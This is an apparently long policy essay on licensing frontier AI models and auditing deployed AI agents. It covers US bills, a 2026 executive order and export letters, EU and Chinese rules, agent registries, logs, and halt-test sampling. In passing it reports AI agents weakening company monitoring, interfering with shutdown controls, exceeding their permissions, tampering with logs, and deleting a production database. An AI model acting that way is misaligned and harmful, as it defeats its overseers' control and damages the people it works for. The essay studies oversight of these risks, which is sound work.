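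Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the July attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would more likely cover the two OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring in October, because they were doing ordinary work, but only if OpenAI also sold access to the same model.

The fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million for defying an order. A company that earned $20 billion a year from a system, or about $55 million a day, could pay the larger fine and still make money. The department could ask the Attorney General to go to court, but the bill has no prison sentences. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, but it is still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

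### What the administration did in June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, directing agencies to develop a secret test of how well models can hack and to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models" (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. They could also ask whether a model was covered and help choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

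The order says it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before the company could make its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, available to any foreign person anywhere.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce sends the letter, and the public loses access to Anthropic's models |
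| 26 June | A second letter exempts certain trusted partners; OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 models to partners at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with added safeguards; Mythos 5 stays limited to approved US institutions |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework but keeps it secret |

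National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that none of the Anthropic episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made with Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

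### Is this a licence?

The export letters created a licence in the strict sense, because Anthropic could not lawfully offer its models to foreigners without one. OpenAI, by contrast, agreed to a request, and the June order gave the government no power to punish a refusal. Just Security argues that the administration could not have used the order to make licensing mandatory without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress.

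But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, which made the programme voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. This is the more convincing view of how the system works in practice, since a company with billions of dollars at stake has little reason to test whether it can safely refuse.

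Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without clear rules. Under ordinary licensing, an applicant can read the criteria, get reasons for a refusal and appeal. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government may reasonably review models before release, but finds that it has done so without published criteria or deadlines. She suggests publishing the threshold for review while keeping the tests secret, much as export rules have long stated which strengths of encryption they cover. In October, Conner (2026) still listed the question of which models the framework covers as unanswered in *The Many Open Questions*.

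The FRONTIER Act would fix some of this. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Under the bill, Anthropic could have requested a hearing and seen the government's evidence, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. But courts generally could not review a provisional order, so the episode could have ended before a judge looked at it. The bill would make its emergency orders the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration might get around this by giving a different reason for the restriction.

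The June system also provides very little information about containment. Its secret test measures whether a model is good at hacking, but a developer could keep a very capable model in an excellent sandbox, or a weaker one in a sandbox with an open internet connection.

### Europe and China

The EU requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a safety report, normally before they release a model. They do not need the Commission's approval to release the model, but the Commission can later require them to restrict or withdraw it.

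China's system is closer to a licence. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must generally pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government in effect has a veto over which AI products people can use and what content they may produce. China also sets a numerical standard, which the American bills lack. Under its technical guidance, companies draw at least 1,000 test questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. But the test covers a model's answers, including whether they contain politically forbidden content, so a model could pass it and still break out of its sandbox.

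### A company with an agent to release

Suppose a company has built an agent that books travel, writes software and manages customers' accounts. Training it took 3 × 10^26 operations and $300 million of computing. Over three years, the company has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI. The table shows what each proposal would require the company to provide if enacted, and what the current American measures involve.

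| | Boundary | Tracking | Halt | Evidence | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's plan | No escape or unsafe outside access | Tracked chips and declared uses | Shutdown procedures | Risk plan and safety case | New regulator |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Recommendations only | None | None | Government tests; code and weights on request | Energy Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Whatever the company's framework sets | Company registration and incident reports | Government may order one | Framework, public report and audits | Licensed verifier |
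| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Incident reports | Company must be able to stop the agent | None required before release | Homeland Security, after an order |
| June order | None published | None published | None published | Up to 30 days' access, if the company agrees | Government agencies |
| September accord | Depends on the coming standards | Depends on the coming standards | Depends on the coming standards | Audit | Outside auditor |

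Under ControlAI's plan, the company would have needed permission before it started training. It would also have had to name the agent's purposes, which is hard to do for a product that customers can use for almost anything.

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the developer could release the agent even if the tests went badly, as long as it had cooperated. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could publish its report and release the agent on the same day, and the verifier might not examine the agent until months later. The Kill Switch Act might not apply in the first year, because its revenue test, read literally, counts money earned from the technology in the previous calendar year, and a new agent would have earned nothing.

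None of the bills sets a limit on how often the agent may exceed a customer's instructions.

### Large firms and scarce experts

Licensing can protect large companies from competition, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over more customers. To address this, the FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for companies with billions in revenue. But a small company could also build a dangerous model, especially as training gets cheaper. The bill lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, some dangerous models could fall outside the bill. A threshold based on tested abilities would track the danger more closely, but a developer might not know whether it needed a licence until it had trained the model.

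Governments also have few people who can judge a frontier model. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by thezvi, quotes Trahan's proposal to address this by accrediting private organisations to work inside the companies. This delegated review would carry risks similar to those at Boeing, because the developer would choose and hire its verifier, and a lenient verifier could win more business.

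The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned the company. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, which would make them easier to recruit but weaken one reason to be careful. The Commerce Department would still need experts of its own to recognise a bad verifier.

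### How long a review can take

An earlier draft of the June order allowed the government 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. The final limit of 30 days is short compared with the ten months the FDA usually takes to review a new drug. But a company that updated its model every month and waited 30 days each time would always have a version under review.

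A regulator could spend most of its time on changes that affect containment, such as a new ability to hack or a new connection to outside systems. It could approve minor updates automatically, as ControlAI proposes for similar applications. It would need to define "minor update" carefully, because a small amount of extra training can change what a model will do.

### Free speech and fair procedure

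The First Amendment makes it hard for the US government to block publication in advance. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to bear the burden of proof and could hold up a film only briefly before a court ruled on it. If judges applied the same standard to weights, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review might be too long.

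Approval also gives officials leverage over a company. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could start by demanding safety information and later demand changes to a model's output. The Center for American Progress describes how a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse it to the other.

These are good reasons to write narrow rules and let courts enforce them, but weaker reasons to have no rules, since the events of June happened without a licensing law. Containment is also a safer subject for a licence than a model's answers, because an official can check whether a sandbox has an internet connection without judging the model's politics.

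### Chinese models and open weights

RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned that the June restrictions could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. Customers have alternatives to American models. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, according to National Law Review. Two weeks after Fable 5 came back, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard.

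An unpredictable restriction probably does more damage than a published one, because foreign customers cannot plan for it. In June, President Macron of France warned at a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that America's ability to turn off its models overnight would hurt the companies that make them. A requirement to keep training runs offline would not have this effect, since customers would still get the finished model, but it would add costs that Chinese developers might not have to pay.

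Open-weight models are harder to shut down because anyone can run a copy once the weights are published, and the developer can't stop every copy. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer and people who knowingly worked with it, but not strangers with their own copies. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted or similar service, so it might not cover a company that only publishes weights.

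A licence could treat the release of weights as a separate step that needs stronger proof, as it might for fertile salmon, which are more dangerous than sterile ones if they escape. Researchers and small companies would lose some useful free models, and the rule would not affect weights that a foreign developer had already published.

### Paying for the damage instead

Some of these objections would not apply if developers could release models without permission but had to pay for any harm the models caused. Officials would not have to predict which models are dangerous, and developers, who know the most about their models, would have a reason to make them safer. Hawley has also supported this approach. In September 2025, he and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue the developers in federal court.

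Liability suits harms that are limited and easy to trace, such as an agent emptying a customer's bank account. It works less well when the possible damage exceeds the company's wealth. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that prevented the disaster would benefit society, but the developer would expect to save money by leaving it out.

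Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap, as it does for tiger owners, if an insurer were willing to cover such a large loss. The insurer would want evidence of containment before setting a price, and would face many of the same technical questions as a licensing authority.

The injured party also has to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face did not at first know whose models had attacked it in July.

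## AI agents already in use: how they could be found and audited

Many companies cannot list the AI agents they use. If Congress required licences for AI agents, it would also have to decide what to do about the agents already in use, which nobody has counted. The FDA's Drug Efficacy Study is a useful precedent because the agency had to track down thousands of copied drugs whose makers had never applied for approval. The NRC's older reactors are a less close precedent because the NRC never had to search for them.

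### What surveys show about the fleet

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agent products and mentions a website that lists more than 600. But one product can run as any number of copies, and some copies exist only for the few minutes a task takes.

Most other figures come from asking companies. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, surveyed security staff in late 2025 for *Enterprises Are in a "Time-to-Trust" Phase* (2026). It found that 58% of organisations thought they had between 1 and 100 agents. A thousand companies giving this answer could have anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 agents in total. The alliance thought the estimates also reflected confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

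The table adds figures from a second survey, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), and from a poll by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff. The ISACA figures come from *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) and *The AI Security Gap*.

| What respondents said | Share | Who asked |
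|---|---|---|
| We keep a real-time registry of our agents | 21% | Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata Identity |
| We can reliably trace agents' actions in all our systems | 28% | Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata Identity |
| We found an agent we did not know about in the past year | 82% | Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security |
| We have a formal process for retiring agents | 21% | Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security |
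| We have a documented way to shut down AI systems and test it regularly | 12% | ISACA |
| I do not know how long it would take to halt an AI system | 56% | ISACA |

Strata and Token, which sell products for managing agents, paid for the alliance's surveys and helped write the questions. The surveys had only 285 and 418 respondents. ISACA's poll is larger and more independent, although ISACA sells AI training. None of these percentages is precise, but the surveyed companies are clearly too confident. In the Token survey, 68% were confident that they could see their agents, and 82% had found one they did not know about, so at least half of the respondents were confident despite having found an unknown agent.

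ISACA also found that 32% of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour, while 7% thought it would take longer. Most of these estimates must be unverified, because few respondents test the process.

Companies that make agents leave much of their safety information unpublished. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 products and found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases. Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others had no documented way to do so, although they could act without supervision. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the products, so the products may have safeguards that are not publicly documented. The companies had four weeks to submit corrections, but only four made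 substantive comments.

### Thirty incidents or tens of thousands

Incident counts vary even more. ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, unauthorised payments and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a ledger of agents' harmful actions kept by the security company Manifold. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* ("354 AI agent security incidents, 127 with actual harm", 2026) covers a third collection, the Orca AI Incident Archive.

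| Collection | Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna database | 30 | Since 2022 | Incidents involving autonomous agents |
| Manifold ledger | 59 | July 2025 to September 2026 | Public reports of harm that the agent's operator did not intend |
| Orca archive | 354, of which 127 caused confirmed harm | December 2024 to September 2026 | Also attacks by people using agents, research findings and policy news |

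Only 25 of the Orca records concern agents running out of control, which is close to the Vienna figure. But all three collections depend on someone noticing an incident and making it public, so their counts are almost certainly too low. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases. Some of those were routine internal tests, so the number of real incidents among them is smaller.

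The public reports also usually leave out the details an auditor would most want. Only 12% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger include the exact model and version, and 24% include a full account of the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public data excludes useful but sensitive records, such as an agent's written reasoning and its browser history.

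### Identifiers and registries

An agent identifier would work like a drone's remote identification, linking the agent's actions to somebody responsible for them. ChatGPT Agent already has part of such a system. OpenAI uses a secret key to digitally sign each request the agent sends to a website. The website checks the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes, so nobody can forge it without stealing the secret key. None of the other 29 products in the index did this.

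The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which customer gave the order. To show that, OpenAI would have to add a customer number, which it could match to a name if a court asked. Using the same number on every website would reduce the customer's privacy, because shops, clinics and newspapers could combine their records. Using a different number for each website would prevent most of this, although OpenAI could still link the numbers.

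An operator can evade the system by not signing anything. Six of the 30 products appear to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. The maker of one, Browser Use, advertises that its agent browses "like a human".

A registry lists agents along with their owners, the models they run on and the systems they can reach. If an unfamiliar agent turns up in a hospital's network, staff can look it up and call the owner. Most unknown agents in the Token survey were probably not malicious, since they typically came from internal automation, custom tools and features built into other software. An employee who sets up an agent may not think to register it, and an agent that starts other agents could make the registry out of date within seconds.

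Registries also create a new risk, because a list of every agent that can open patient files would be very useful to a hacker. A public register could name the product and the responsible company, while the organisation kept the access details private.

### Logs and providers' records

SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* recommends recording an agent's instructions, available tools, actions, settings and outputs in an activity log, along with who gave it authority. It also recommends connecting the log to a registry, since an investigator cannot tell whether an agent exceeded its permissions without knowing what they were.

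Agents can tamper with logs they can reach. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga therefore recommends relying on logs from the systems the agent acts on. For example, a bank's record of a transfer is better evidence than the agent's record, but it may show only that an employee's account made the transfer. In the Strata survey, 43% of organisations used or planned to use usernames and passwords for agents. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity.

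Companies must also keep logs long enough to still have them when an incident comes to light. The median incident in Manifold's ledger became public 70 days after the agent's first action. A victim that deletes its logs after 60 days would have lost the record of that first action by the time most of these incidents became public. Keeping logs longer reduces privacy, because they may contain private messages, medical questions and everything an employee looked up.

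AI companies also keep records of which account each request is billed to, and cloud companies keep records of who rented which chips. Nearly all the products in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the records of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reveal many agents their owners had forgotten. An authority could search for accounts that send requests day and night, then ask the account holders what they are running.

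This search would miss agents on privately owned computers, and a stolen account would point to the wrong person. The Orca archive has 55 records in which credentials were misused, typically to run AI at someone else's expense. The search would also let the authority see how millions of people use AI. Account names and volumes of use would be enough for a first search, and the authority could be required to get a court order before reading what customers wrote.

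### The Stop Rogue AI Act and federal standards

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill written by Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make some of these tools more common. Gottheimer's office says in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that the bill was introduced on 9 September 2026. Soon afterwards, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed it as announced but not formally introduced.

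The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding AI agents, verifying who built and runs them, monitoring them, and cutting off their access. NIST would have a year to do this, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most organisations would not have to follow the standards, but federal agencies would, and companies bidding for new federal contracts would come under pressure to do the same.

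Nothing in the sponsors' summary requires an AI agent to pass a test, so a number plate is a better comparison for the bill than Gottheimer's "driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. Each organisation would keep its own inventory, and the government would get no national list. Still, federal contracts can spread a standard widely, because a supplier that has built an inventory for one customer can use it for the rest.

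Axios also mentions a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, that would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents. The bill is closer to delegated review.

Existing standards are voluntary. In February 2026, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry standards, shared protocols and security research, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes an accompanying paper on how agents should identify themselves and get authority to act.

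On 16 October, NIST and two security agencies published practices for handling "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent seriously exceeds its limits without anyone telling it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that the practices mainly address the training and testing of advanced agents. Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that the victims of recent incidents were neither training nor testing such agents. The practices also leave out monitoring of the accounts and access tokens that agents use in ordinary operation. Mitiga sells security services, but the objection is sound, because a company would have to switch off those accounts to stop an agent.

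None of these measures creates a government register of agents. China's filing rules come closer, but they apply to AI services offered to the public, not to each agent a customer runs.

### An audit in five steps

An authority could still audit the existing fleet by combining these proposals with methods from other industries.

| Step | What happens | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The organisation lists its agents, and the auditor looks for missing ones | The list is in the Stop Rogue AI Act; the cross-check is inferred |
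| Ranking | The auditor ranks agents by the worst harm their access would allow | Inferred from the FAA's rules for rockets |
| Tests | The auditor tests the boundary and halt on a sample | Inferred from tests of drones and reactors |
| Repair | The authority sets a deadline for fixing each fault | Inferred from airworthiness directives |
| Withdrawal | The organisation cuts off agents that fail or have no owner | The power to revoke access is in the Act; automatic expiry is inferred from the closed scheme for thalidomide |

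The auditor can check the inventory by searching for agents separately, for instance through network traffic and billing records. Suppose the organisation lists 10,000 agents and the search finds 420, of which 400 are on the list. The list then seems to cover about 95% of all agents (400/420), which puts the total near 10,500. That leaves about 500 agents missing from the list, of which the search has found only 20. The number missing is probably higher, because an agent that somebody has hidden from the list is also likely to be harder to find by searching.

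An agent's ranking should depend more on what it can access than on how capable it is. A weak agent that can delete customer records may deserve more attention than a highly capable one that can only draft emails.

The auditor could test whether the agent stays within its permissions by giving it a task that it can complete only by opening a decoy file outside them. This is worth testing directly because agents often exceed their permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey commissioned by another security company, found that this had happened at 53% of organisations.

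The halt test should measure the time from the order to the agent's last action, and check that any agents it started have stopped too. Some actions finish before any halt could take effect. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes how a coding agent deleted a rental software company's data after misinterpreting a routine task. OpenAI's 35-second halt would have come 26 seconds too late. The agent's permissions have to prevent actions like this, but only 11% of organisations in the Token survey automatically block an agent that goes beyond its scope.

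A deadline for repairs needs to specify what happens if it is missed, or owners will gain from delay, as the makers of old drugs did. If an agent's access expired unless it passed the audit, its owner would have a reason to make the repairs on time. Expiry would also cut off abandoned agents that still hold working passwords. A hospital might need time to replace an agent it depends on, so the authority could allow a restricted version to keep running in the meantime.

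### How far to trust the auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading developers. Level 1 matches the best current practice and is the paper's recommended baseline. At Level 2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at Level 4. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

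Any fleet audit in the near future would therefore have trouble with an organisation that deliberately hides agents. The paper also concerns developers, not the thousands of businesses that use their models. Audits of a few developers, including those by the outside auditors promised under the White House accord, would cover the underlying models that most agents share. But each business decides which files and accounts its agent can open, and the developer may never see those settings.

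Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, with new reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring in between. This suits agents well because a customer can connect one to the payroll system in a few minutes, and a test from the day before would be little evidence of how the agent behaves with that access.

### What 300 tests can show

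The auditor now picks 300 of the 10,000 listed agents at random and orders each to stop, and all 300 do. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the listed agents, or 100, would fail to stop. At two hours a test, the sample takes 600 hours, while testing the whole list would take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people.

The result does not cover the 500 agents missing from the list, because the auditor could not have picked them. If none of them would stop, the failure rate for the whole fleet would be at least 500/10,500, or 4.8%. Even testing all 10,000 listed agents would not detect these failures. A cautious auditor could count every missing agent as a failure and report that up to about 600 of the 10,500 might not stop.

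Unregistered agents are also likely to be more dangerous than average. A company that registers an agent has probably given it a stop control too, while someone using an agent to steal data has good reason not to register it. One agent of that kind could do more damage than 100 faulty calendar assistants.

Random sampling can also miss the most dangerous agents on the list. If 20 of the 10,000 can move large sums of money, a random sample of 300 has about a 54% chance of including none of them. The auditor should test all 20 and sample the rest.

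The tests also have to resemble an emergency. Stopping 300 agents one at a time does not show that the organisation can stop 10,000 at once. If the agents share one control service, its failure would leave them all running.

### Is a count worth the trouble?

Registering AI agents could make unregistered ones easier to spot, just as number plates are useful because a car without one stands out. This would work only if networks and websites turned away agents without an identifier. Otherwise, registration would mostly produce paperwork. Critics can fairly say that registration burdens honest users and misses criminals, as number plates also do.

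The most alarming incidents have also come from developers' own tests, not from agents that businesses bought. Mitiga's co-founder counts about 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute saw unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Eurasia Review stresses that this is not a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. An authority with few experts might do more good by inspecting the developers first.

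About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, who needed records to work out what had happened. PocketOS lost its data to an ordinary commercial agent. A sensible compromise is to make organisations keep their own inventories of agents and to audit only those that can cause serious harm, such as agents that control payments, medical records or industrial equipment. This also avoids a national database of everyone's assistants. Lawler argues that a pause in AI development would not produce such an inventory, and he is right that agents already in hospitals and power companies would keep running during a pause.

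A separate system for agents could also make security worse. SC Media warns that a new monitoring tool can become "a second console nobody watches" and recommends sending records about agents to the security systems that staff already use.

### Models that nobody can recall

If auditors find that an open-weight model is dangerous, its developer cannot withdraw the copies that other people already have. Checks therefore have to apply to the computers that host the model, the systems it tries to enter, or the people who use it.

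Large models need expensive chips, so many users rent the chips or pay a company to run the model. An authority could order these hosts to stop offering a version of a model with a known fault. A host can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, but a little extra training changes the fingerprint. Users can also move to a foreign host or buy their own chips, and fewer will need a host as smaller models improve.

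Access checks do not depend on who made the model or where it runs. A bank can require a valid identifier from any agent that tries to make a payment, and refuse agents without one. But an agent can impersonate a person, and to keep such agents out, the bank may have to demand stronger proof of identity from its human customers. Such proof is reasonable for a large payment but intrusive for reading a news site. Companies could also use access checks against competitors. Amazon has threatened legal action over Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, which did not identify itself as an agent. A shop is entitled to know who is visiting, but it may also have commercial reasons to block a rival's shopping assistant.

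Rules on use are easiest to enforce against organisations that regulators already supervise. A health regulator could require a hospital using either open or closed models to test that its agents stay within their boundaries and can be halted. Such a requirement would not stop a criminal with a private copy, against whom the remaining defences are secure networks and the police.

Open weights also have advantages for containment. Outside researchers can examine the model without asking the developer's permission. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers can keep patients' data inside the building and stop the agent by cutting the power.
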